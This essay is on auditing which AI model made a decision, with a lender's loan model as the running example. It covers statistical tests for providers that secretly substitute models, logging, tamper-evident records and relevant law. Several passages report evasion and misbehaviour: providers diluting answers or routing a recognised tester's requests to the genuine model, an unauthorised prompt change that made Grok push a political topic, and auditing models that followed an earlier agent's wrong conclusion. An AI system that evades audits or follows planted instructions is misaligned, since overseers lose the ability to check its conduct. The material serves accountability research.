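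The outsider has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and write sound firmware. The chip must also keep its secrets from someone who measures its timing or power use. This is a particular concern because a dishonest lender would own the machine and could spend months trying to extract the key, which would let it sign false reports about any software. The attested software must also be public and easy to rebuild, or the outsider could verify the signature but not tell what software the signed hash identifies.

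### Testing a service from outside

The methods described so far need the provider's cooperation, but customers can test a service without it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company that sells access to language models might charge for a large model and answer with a smaller one from the same family, a different company's model or an altered version. Customers see only the text, so they can't tell directly which model produced it.

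Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and compared them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set. A common way to measure this is

gap = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

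The gap between two sets of answers from the same model should be close to zero. Researchers used a test of this kind on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the services differed measurably from those produced by Meta's released weights. This did not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model to save memory or added a hidden watermark to its text.

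*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and used the 2024 test as a second check on three of them. At one, the answers supposedly from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from those of the official models on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers collected.

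A provider can make detection harder by using a different model for only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and cites work showing that a weaker model can learn to imitate the features auditors look for. A provider that recognises a tester's account could also send that tester's requests to the right model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for dilution. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

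z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A token is more surprising the lower the probability the model gave it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers. The test first corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

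The researchers tried this test on 26 services they considered honest, and no service had false alarms in more than 6.9 percent of its audits. They then created mixtures in which another model wrote 10 percent of the answers. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. They also tried the 2024 test with 200 requests in two settings, and it never caught the substitution. But the new test failed completely in one setting, even with 400 requests, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, as served by its own developer.

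An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents, not counting a few minutes of GPU time, so customers can repeat it often. It is less useful to the refused applicant because it estimates how a service behaves in general and can't show which model handled a particular application.

| Method | What a successful check supports | What the checker must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a sample | nearly all decisions match the committed model | an auditor with the weights, and a complete list of decisions | one extra run per sampled decision |
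| Cryptographic proof | this decision follows from the committed model and input | the cryptography and the checking program | 40 to 95 times the computation of an ordinary run |
| Attested hardware | this machine loaded the committed software and weights | the chip's manufacturer and its resistance to attack | special chips |
| Statistical test | the service's answers resemble the claimed model's | a genuine reference copy, and that the provider didn't recognise the test | a few hundred requests |

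Receipts and replays are probably enough for a lender that publishes its weights, since applicants can replay their own decisions and auditors can check a sample of the rest. Cryptographic proofs are more useful when the weights must stay secret and nobody trusts a single auditor. Attested hardware is a reasonable compromise if the lender is unlikely to attack its own chips.

### When the rule itself is bad

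Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy. With the weights (1, 1, −2), the lender refuses an applicant who earns £100,000 and owes nothing, because the score is 1 − 2 × 10 = −19. It approves an applicant with no income and a debt of £4,000, whose score is 0.2. The lender could still issue a valid proof that each decision followed its rule.

A proof can also cover properties other than consistency. For example, Kroll and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could run its program a second time with the applicant's sex reversed and prove, without revealing the program, that the result stays the same. Somebody still has to decide which properties a fair rule should have and state them precisely enough to prove. None of these proofs explains why a network with billions of weights refused an applicant.

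## Recording the prompts, settings and components around the model

A lender can prove that its published weights produced an output and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan, because the proof covers only the arithmetic that turned the input into the output. It doesn't show where the input came from or what other software did with the output. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, notes that two systems with identical weights can behave very differently because of the software around them.

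The three-weight loan formula has almost no components around it. Suppose the lender replaces it with an open-weight language model that reads an applicant's loan file and writes "approve" or "refuse" with a short reason.

### How the surrounding parts change an answer

The lender starts every request with a system prompt, instructions that the applicant never sees. The model reads these instructions and the loan file as one text, so changing an instruction can change how the model handles the file. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, tested this on models from three leading developers. The models treated Black applicants worse than otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates. A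 lender that deleted this instruction might bring the discrimination back without changing the weights.

Sampling settings control how the program picks a word from the probabilities that the network computes. Suppose the network gives "refuse" a raw score one point higher than "approve", and no other word has a realistic chance. Then

chance of "approve" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/T))

where T is a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the applicant has a 27 percent chance of approval, and at 0.5 a 12 percent chance. At zero, the program always picks "refuse". Above zero, the random seed determines which word comes out. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable words, up to a chosen total probability. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7, approval becomes impossible, because "refuse" alone has 73 percent.

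Customers can't always choose these settings. The experiments in *Audit Without Verification* (2026) had to use the provider's default temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 because the model didn't accept any temperature setting.

Retrieved documents, memory and tools all add text to the input while the system runs. In July 2025, xAI explained why its chatbot Grok 4 had been giving a strange answer to the question "What is your surname?" Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The answer came from the search result, so nobody could have found it by inspecting the weights. Similarly, a lender's search of a credit register could return somebody else's record.

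Filters can block a request or an answer, and a router can send the request to a different model. The lender may also run a compressed version of its weights, which stores each number with fewer digits to save memory. Compression can change a decision. In the loan formula, training earlier produced the weights (0.48, −0.04, −1.39). An applicant with an income of £14,000 and no debt scores 1 − 1.39 × 0.672, or about 0.07, an approval. Rounding each weight to the nearest half gives (0.5, 0, −1.5), and the same applicant scores −0.05, a refusal.

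*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that compressing an open model by storing its numbers in 8 bits lost almost nothing. But when one 4-bit format was used in part of the smaller version, the network's output scores were no longer valid numbers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing language models, warns that some hosting companies may serve compressed versions without telling customers.

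The program that runs the weights matters too. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five ways of running the same models on the same graphics card. Four of them loaded numerically identical weights. The fifth, the popular program Ollama, loaded its own version of the file, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of its difference in scores came from the program rather than the file. An auditor who replays a decision with different software would face the same problem.

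### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to ordinary questions on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review of prompt changes and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

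xAI promised more checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It didn't name the person responsible or publish the exact change. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of who edited its prompt is worth no more than the text it has read on the subject.

Publishing the prompts helped, but published prompts, like published code, can differ from what is in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced them to a 7 July update to "an upstream code path". In its explanation, xAI quoted a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line appeared nowhere in the published history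 of Grok's prompts. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and he suggested updating them automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

Nobel and colleagues attribute the July messages to a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both instructions may have contributed. Outsiders can't tell which mattered without a record of the full text Grok received before each reply.

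### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In the second case, users complained in August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse, although nobody had changed a prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run its models.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too.

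The second fault came from a bad configuration that sometimes gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was in a compiler. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its system on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token. Different parts of the calculation used different numbers of digits and ranked different tokens as most probable. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before or after the method, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

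If this happened when the lender's model made its decision, the software would discard "refuse" and write "approve". A replay on working software would produce "refuse", and an auditor might suspect that somebody had favoured the applicant. A record of the software version and the hardware would help the auditor trace the discrepancy to the compiler instead.

Anthropic's regular tests missed the faults, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, but outsiders have only its word for this and for the rest of the account.

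Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that a product can get worse even when the model it uses is fine. It describes three changes to the company's programming tool in March and April 2026. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful. The third added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in that instruction, but it later lowered scores by 3 percent on one test in a broader set. None of these changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so testing the models that way would not have revealed the problems.

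### Conversations that switch models

The third case is a deliberate feature. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a 2026 help page, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If they flag a request as potentially dangerous, Claude may rerun it on a less capable model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing unusual.

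According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 currently go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it limited Fable's help with developing advanced AI models. After an outcry in June 2026, it apologised and made those limits visible too, as Willison reported.

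A lender that builds its own system on Anthropic's programming interface gets automatic switching only if it sets it up. Without it, a blocked request returns a code for the reason instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to look for the code "refusal". Suppose an applicant's company tests other companies' computer security, and the business plan in the loan file triggers a classifier. A carelessly written program could treat "refusal" as the model's decision on the loan and send the applicant a rejection letter, although no model had considered the application.

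### A record of one refusal

The Government Office for Science suggested in 2016 that departments could make their decisions more transparent by keeping digital records of how they reached them. A system with this many parts needs a detailed record. The table shows an invented example for our applicant, who earns £10,000 and owes £20,000.

| Field | Entry | Question nobody could answer without it |
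|---|---|---|
| Model | hash of the 8-bit weights | Did the lender use the model it had published and tested? |
| Prompt | version 14, full text, name of the person who approved it | What instructions did the model receive, and who allowed them? |
| Full input | the loan file exactly as the model received it | Did the lender enter the right figures? |
| Retrieved text | credit-register entry showing a missed payment, fetched at 11:41 | Did the decision rest on something false or out of date? |
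| Settings and seed | temperature 0.5, top-p 0.99, seed 4417 | Would another random draw have led to approval? |
| Software and hardware | program versions and type of chip | If a replay differs, could rounding or a fault explain it? |
| Raw output | "refuse: missed payment, high debt" | Did the lender's program read the answer correctly? |
| Filters and routing | no filter triggered, no change of model | Did this model answer, or did another part of the system? |
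| Official | opened the file at 11:42:10, accepted at 11:42:18, no comment | Did a person make any judgement? |

Suppose the applicant has never missed a payment, and the entry belongs to someone with the same name. An auditor runs the model on the recorded input and finds an 88 percent chance of "refuse". When the auditor deletes the false entry, the chance falls to 30 percent. This shows that the entry made a large difference, without the auditor having to interpret any weights.

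If the record contained only a link to the register, the auditor would see the register as it stood on the day of the audit. Somebody might have corrected the mistake by then. In that case, the replay would probably result in approval for the applicant, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the outcome had changed because of the register, the random draw or a different model.

The full input matters because companies usually write prompts by filling in a template. The slides for Bowen and colleagues' *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks* show a template with blanks for the credit score, income, loan amount, state and race. Someone with only the template would know that the model received the applicant's race, but not which race.

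Recording this much is practical. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, kept the prompt and raw responses for each of 262,563 decisions that called a language model. The first response was unusable in 11 cases. In one of these, repeated retries also failed, so a fixed rule made the decision. The log recorded why, so a reader can identify the one decision the model didn't make.

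A lender that rents a closed model can't fill in the whole table. It has no weights to hash and may not know the hardware. Customers also can't verify whether a closed model's answer involved hidden preprocessing or routing, as *compar:IA* points out. The lender can still make its own part of the process repeatable. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) asked a model for an answer, asked again with a different prompt or a different model, and used a fixed rule to decide whether to act on the result. The hosted service didn't reliably reproduce its answers, but anyone with the recorded answers could apply the rule again and get the same decision. A repeatable decision may still be a bad one. The strictest version acted on 70 percent of the questions without human help, including 16 percent of those the model answered wrongly.

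### Privacy and storage

A complete record contains everything sensitive in the loan file and, in our example, a stranger's missed payment. The tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) avoids storing this information by keeping only hashes of its prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text. But nobody can recover a loan file from a hash, so if the lender keeps only hashes, the applicant can't discover the false credit entry.

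A better compromise is to encrypt the full text, let applicants see their own records, and log each time staff open one. The lender can delete the text once the appeal period and any legal duty to keep it have ended. It should remove other people's details from the applicant's copy, although in this case the applicant needs to know enough about the entry to say that it belongs to someone else.

The text of a 4,000-token loan file takes up roughly 20 kilobytes, so a million such files would fit on a 32-gigabyte memory card. The activations for one file could take gigabytes, but the lender doesn't need to store them because an auditor can recompute them from the input. The lender does need to keep every version of the weights it has used, and each version takes about 32 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion 8-bit weights. Keeping the old software and chips working for years may be harder than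 keeping the files.

### Protecting the log from changes

The lender writes the log, so it could also change the log after a complaint. An append-only log makes this harder because the system can add entries but not edit or delete them. A common design links the entries with hashes, each calculated from the new entry and the previous hash.

In a toy version, the code for each entry is the last two digits of the sum of the entry and 7 times the previous code, starting from zero. The entries 17, 42 and 58 get the codes 17, 61 (from 7 × 17 + 42 = 161) and 85 (from 7 × 61 + 58 = 485). If somebody later changes the 42 to 43, the last two codes become 62 and 92. Real hashes are much longer, so finding a different entry that gives the same code is practically impossible.

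The lender could still change an entry and recalculate every code after it. To make such changes detectable, it has to send the latest code regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a newspaper. If the regulator received 85 on Monday and the log shows 92 for the same entry on Friday, the regulator can tell, without seeing any loan files, that someone has changed that entry or an earlier one.

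This protects entries only after the lender has written them. Signed receipts let applicants catch false or missing entries, but applicants will mostly check refusals. As Kroll and colleagues point out, people who audit their own decisions won't expose rule-breaking that worked in their favour. An auditor has to sample approvals to find out whether the lender is approving loans for its directors' friends.

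The log should cover changes to the system as well as individual decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record that connects technical changes with the people who approved them and any exceptions they granted. At xAI, an employee bypassed the review of prompt changes. A log that automatically saved the prompt in use would still have recorded the new text and shown that it lacked an approval.

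### The official who always accepts

Our record shows that the official accepted the refusal after eight seconds. The loan file is about 3,000 words, which would take 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The official can't have read it, so the lender shouldn't tell the applicant that a person reviewed the case.

Most records will be less clear. An official who accepts 1,000 recommendations in a row may be careless, or may have an unusually good model. The lender can find out by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the official's normal work and stopping the resulting letters before they go out. An official who catches half of such mistakes has a 3 percent chance of missing five in a row. The lender could also have officials write down their own decision before they see the model's, for a random sample of cases. This takes longer, but it shows how often the advice changed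 someone's mind.

Replacing the official with a second AI model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Audit Without Verification* asked language models to find where an error had started in a chain of AI agents. When the researchers added an earlier agent's wrong conclusion to an otherwise identical report, the auditing models tended to follow it and became far worse at finding the true source. People may or may not be as easy to mislead, but a lender can reduce the risk for both human and AI reviewers by showing them the evidence before the recommendation.

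## Choosing what to demand in law: code, explanation or access

Few lenders will publish their weights, issue signed receipts or open their logs unless the law makes them. In 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, proposed an early disclosure law for the city's own agencies. At a hearing that October, he complained that a computer assigned public housing and asked on what basis. His bill covered agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. It would have required them to publish the source code and let anyone submit data to the system and see the result. Kagan reports in *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice* that the proposal was 71 words long and gave agencies four months to comply.

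Kagan doubted that the code would help most people. To test this, Kagan downloaded 277 megabytes of router software that the manufacturer had published, and learned nothing about how the router worked. An engineer would have learned more, as one did from the code of New York's DNA software. But even an engineer can't find a neural network's rule in its code, because the rule depends on the weights, which Vacca's bill did not mention.

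The other half of the bill would have been more useful for examining a neural network. Someone an agency had refused could have entered their own details, changed one and seen whether the answer changed. If the system had approved their real details, they would have had evidence that something else had decided their case. But an agency could still have connected the public test page to a different version of the program.

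The city's technology department urged caution. A trade group whose members included Google and Facebook suggested there might be better ways to address the council's concerns. The council dropped the demand for source code and created a task force, which had 18 months to recommend how to detect harm to particular groups and how to give affected people an explanation. Agencies didn't have to follow its recommendations if doing so would reveal proprietary information or interfere with a police investigation. Some members of the task force later complained that the city hadn't told them which systems its agencies used.

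### A refusal over €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the credit agency had not provided it. The Vienna court that had to enforce this finding didn't know exactly what the agency should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

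CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists the information the Vienna court wanted: the customer's data, the formula, the value the agency had given the customer for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The court also wanted the scores of other people whom the agency had assessed by the same rule in the six months before and after.

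The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe its procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their data it used and how (case C-203/22, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Sending them an algorithm isn't enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The right to an explanation exists so that people can challenge a decision, and few can do that with a formula. The court suggested telling them how far different data would have changed the result.

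The loan model shows why this can be better than a formula. With the weights (1, 1, −2), the lender could send our refused applicant the line

score = 1 − 2 × max(0, income + debt)

or it could write: "We refuse anyone whose income and debt together reach £5,000. With your income, we would have refused you even if you had no debt." Both are accurate, but the second makes it obvious to anybody that the lender penalises people for earning money. A lender with a network of a billion weights could not state its whole rule like this. It could still rerun the network with a smaller debt and report the result.

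Such an explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the weights are (−1, 1, −2), so the model refuses people whose debt exceeds their income by £5,000 or more. Our applicant, who earns £10,000 and owes £20,000, would have got the loan with either a debt below £15,000 or an income above £15,000. A lender that reports only the debt threshold has told the truth, but an applicant about to start a better-paid job would have preferred to know the income threshold.

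The applicant also has to trust that the explanation describes the real decision. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the judgment requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", but the applicant can't check that account alone. The other people's scores on the Vienna court's list might have helped, though they are also those people's personal data. Two people with identical data but different scores would have shown that the agency had not applied one rule consistently.

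If a company considers material like this, or a trade secret, to be protected, the CJEU requires the company to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't let trade secrets override the applicant's right in every case. An authority that receives the formula and the records can rerun the decision, so this part of the ruling may be more useful than the explanation itself for establishing which model made the decision.

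The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender could point to the official who accepted the model's refusal after eight seconds and argue that a person had decided. The CJEU had narrowed this loophole in an earlier case about the German credit agency Schufa by treating the agency's score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relies heavily on it. French law goes further for public bodies. Even when an algorithm only advised an official, they must on request tell people how much it contributed to the decision, what data it used, and what the parameters and their weighting were in that person's case. American lenders must give the main specific reasons for refusing credit, and can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low.

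### The electricity discount program

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo), in *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. A supplier enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns what amounts to a green or red flag, which the supplier must follow, but it gives no reasons for a red one.

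Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's code in 2018, along with the program's specification and test results. Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program does and a set of test cases, which two lower courts considered sufficient. Civio disagreed, saying it had found that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules didn't require.

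The government's main arguments were copyright and security. The Supreme Court accepted that copyright covers the code, but held that this didn't justify keeping it secret. Copyright mainly lets creators earn back their investment, which matters less when a government writes a program to carry out its own legal duties. The court added that the government could limit the risk of misuse, for example by forbidding Civio to redistribute the code or by requiring confidentiality. Civio could therefore get access to the code without it becoming public.

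Government experts had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach sensitive data, such as records of disability or domestic violence. The court did not dispute the danger, but it reasoned that disclosure makes flaws in any program more serious, so if this risk were decisive, nobody could get access to source code. It also argued that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early, and noted that Spain had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app. The Heartbleed bug remained in public code for two years, which suggests that the court was somewhat optimistic about how early outsiders find flaws.

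Most importantly, the court held that the documents Civio already had, which described how the program works, were not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program's instructions follow the legal rules. A mistake in an automated system affects everyone in the same position, and Spain had no independent authority to look for such mistakes.

The Austrian and Spanish rulings are compatible because the claimants needed different information, even though one court found an algorithm inadequate and the other an explanation. The Austrian customer wanted to contest one decision, while Civio wanted to check a program that decides for everyone. The Spanish court observed that the GDPR's duty to explain neither requires nor rules out disclosing code.

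BOSCO is also an easier case than a neural network. Its programmers translated published legal conditions into instructions, so a reader can compare the two line by line. If the ministry replaced it with a network trained on past decisions, the same order would give Civio code that didn't contain the decision rule. The court's reasoning might extend to the weights, because the court said the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters behind the code. Anyone who relies on the ruling to investigate a neural network should ask for the weights explicitly.

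Civio sensibly asked for the code "currently in production", but the order doesn't require the ministry to prove that the copy it provides matches the running program. Civio would need a hash or a replay of past decisions to verify the match.

Civio would also need to receive the code. It reported that it still didn't have the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after the original request. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported that Civio was preparing new requests to other agencies and documenting how they resist the ruling. After such a delay, the current code may differ from the code used to refuse somebody in 2018, so a request should cover old versions and the dates when they were in use.

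### Logs and regulators under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives regulators more access than it gives the public. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use them must generally keep these logs for at least six months, though banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law. For a credit system, the Act gives the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't list what each entry must contain. A lender could therefore keep a log that omits the full prompt or the retrieved credit entry, both of which an auditor would need to reconstruct a refusal.

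Regulators can obtain the technical documentation and the training and test data. To get the source code, they must give reasons, and they can have it only if they need it to assess compliance and testing and other checks haven't settled the matter. Putting code last makes sense for a neural network, because tests usually reveal more about its behaviour than code does. But a lender might argue that "source code" doesn't include weights. The Act expressly mentions trained models and their parameters in its rules for the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems, but those bodies don't normally assess credit systems.

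Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions that significantly affect them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so the lender couldn't avoid it by having an official click "accept". It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. CDBF expects the Austrian ruling to influence how courts interpret Article 86.

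Most applicants will have to wait for these rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not apply yet either. Until then, a person refused by a model in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

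### The British register

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. The government first published it in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly.

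Each record begins with a short description for general readers. A longer section names the team responsible and any supplier, and explains why the department uses the tool, how it fits into the decision, what staff do with its output and how people can appeal. This section also describes the model, the data and the main risks. Departments don't have to publish code or weights, and they can withhold details for reasons like those in freedom-of-information law.

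Departments were slow to comply. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that they had published only 33 records by that January. They have added more since, but nobody outside government has a complete list of the tools, so outsiders can't tell what share is missing from the records.

The standard addresses only part of the Government Office for Science's 2016 criticism. Its records describe the data and the people around an algorithm, as the office wanted, but they are static, like a file of code. They give no evidence that the department used the tool in a particular case, or that the tool works as described. Their main benefit is to alert people that a model may have been involved, who otherwise wouldn't know to ask for an explanation or a log. Private lenders don't have to publish such records.

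The table compares what these remedies could establish about a neural network.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What rule does the model follow? | Did that model make this decision? | Does it behave in use as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public self-testing, as Vacca proposed | anyone | partly, by trying different inputs | a mismatch is evidence against it | partly, for the cases people try |
| Explanation under the GDPR | the affected person | for that person's case | only if an authority or court checks | no |
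| Source code, as in the BOSCO case | the public, perhaps in confidence | very little without the weights | no | no |
| Logs, data and tests under the AI Act | regulators | partly | yes, if the logs are complete and genuine | yes, with enough cases |
| British transparency record | the public | a general description | no | only what the department reports |

### The argument over transparency

Legal scholars disagree about how much this disclosure achieves. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues called transparency "a naive solution" and preferred systems that can prove they have followed a fixed rule. The law professor Pauline Kim replied that such tools can't reliably prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. She argued for auditing systems by comparing how their decisions affect different groups.

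Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 400 of 1,000 from another. Every receipt could still be genuine and every proof valid, because the model treats applicants with the same income and debts equally. The gap might come from past discrimination that left one group with lower incomes and larger debts. An audit would reveal the gap, but someone would still have to find out why it exists and whether it is justified.

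Kroll and colleagues also saw a legal obstacle to auditing. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. Kroll and colleagues suggested that the ruling might stop an organisation from correcting a biased algorithm after an audit had exposed the bias. Kim considered this a misreading, because New Haven had taken an opportunity away from identifiable people who had already sat the exam, whereas a lender that changes its model for future applicants takes nothing from anyone in particular.

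Kim has the better argument about discrimination, since proving that a rule was applied consistently can't reveal a gap that the rule itself produces. But an audit also benefits from the commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed, because without them the lender could give the auditor a fairer model than the one it uses, or leave some of its refusals out of the data.

The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* objects to Kroll and colleagues on democratic grounds. If an agency can keep its rule secret as long as it proves that it followed the rule, the public has no say in whether the rule is a good one. The essay also explains why American freedom-of-information law often doesn't help. The law covers only records that an agency controls, which may exclude code licensed from a company, and companies can claim that the code is a trade secret. A study of 157 uses of AI by federal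 agencies found that nearly half involved commercial suppliers. The essay proposes that governments insist on openness when they buy software.

That would also deal with a weakness in the BOSCO precedent. The Spanish court gave copyright little weight partly because the government had written the program itself. A company that sold the same program to the ministry could claim a stronger commercial interest, unless it had agreed to disclosure in the contract.

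Margot Kaminski, a law professor, defends transparency in *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020). She notes that critics argue both that disclosure would be useless and that corporate secrecy will block any useful disclosure. The second complaint is a reason to change the secrecy rules rather than give up on disclosure. Kaminski favours layers of transparency, in which affected people, regulators, outside experts and the public receive different information. The layers can support one another, since a regulator who has seen the weights can check the explanation an applicant received, and applicants' complaints can help the regulator decide where to look.

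### Trade secrets and gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, develop the idea of giving different groups different information. They treat organisations that make decisions as agents of the public, with interests that may differ from the public's. A lender that objects to disclosure may be protecting a real innovation or hiding a bad model. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want regulators and courts to treat claims about trade secrets and gaming as open to challenge.

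They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that gets people a favourable decision they shouldn't get. An applicant who moves a debt into a relative's name before applying is gaming the lender's model, but one who pays off the debt is not, even if they did it only because they had learned how the model works. The risk of gaming also depends on what the lender discloses. Applicants could exploit an exact cut-off, but they gain nothing from knowing how often the model is wrong. X's decision to withhold its spam filters is easier to defend on these grounds than its earlier refusal to publish how much weight it gives a like.

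The minimum disclosure would be an error profile, Cofone and Strandburg's term for a record of how often a system makes each kind of mistake and whether the rates differ between groups. Suppose the lender refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, but approves only 50 of every 1,000 who would default. Such a lopsided profile would create a presumption that the lender must disclose more, which the lender could try to rebut. If a default costs the lender £5,000 and a repaid loan earns it £500, it has a commercial reason to turn away up to ten good borrowers to avoid one bad one. A regulator might accept that reason for a personal loan but reject it for a public benefit, where a wrongful refusal can leave someone without heating.

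The public could see the error rates while only the regulator saw the code and weights. This would let outsiders judge whether the model behaves acceptably without giving competitors a copy. Our applicant would still need an individual explanation of why the lender refused them.

The proposal also depends on figures that a lender may not have. A lender's ordinary records don't show how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a law that relied on error profiles would have to require lenders to approve some applicants at random as a trial. Otherwise a lender could publish an accurate default rate for the loans it made but would have nothing to report about the people it turned away.
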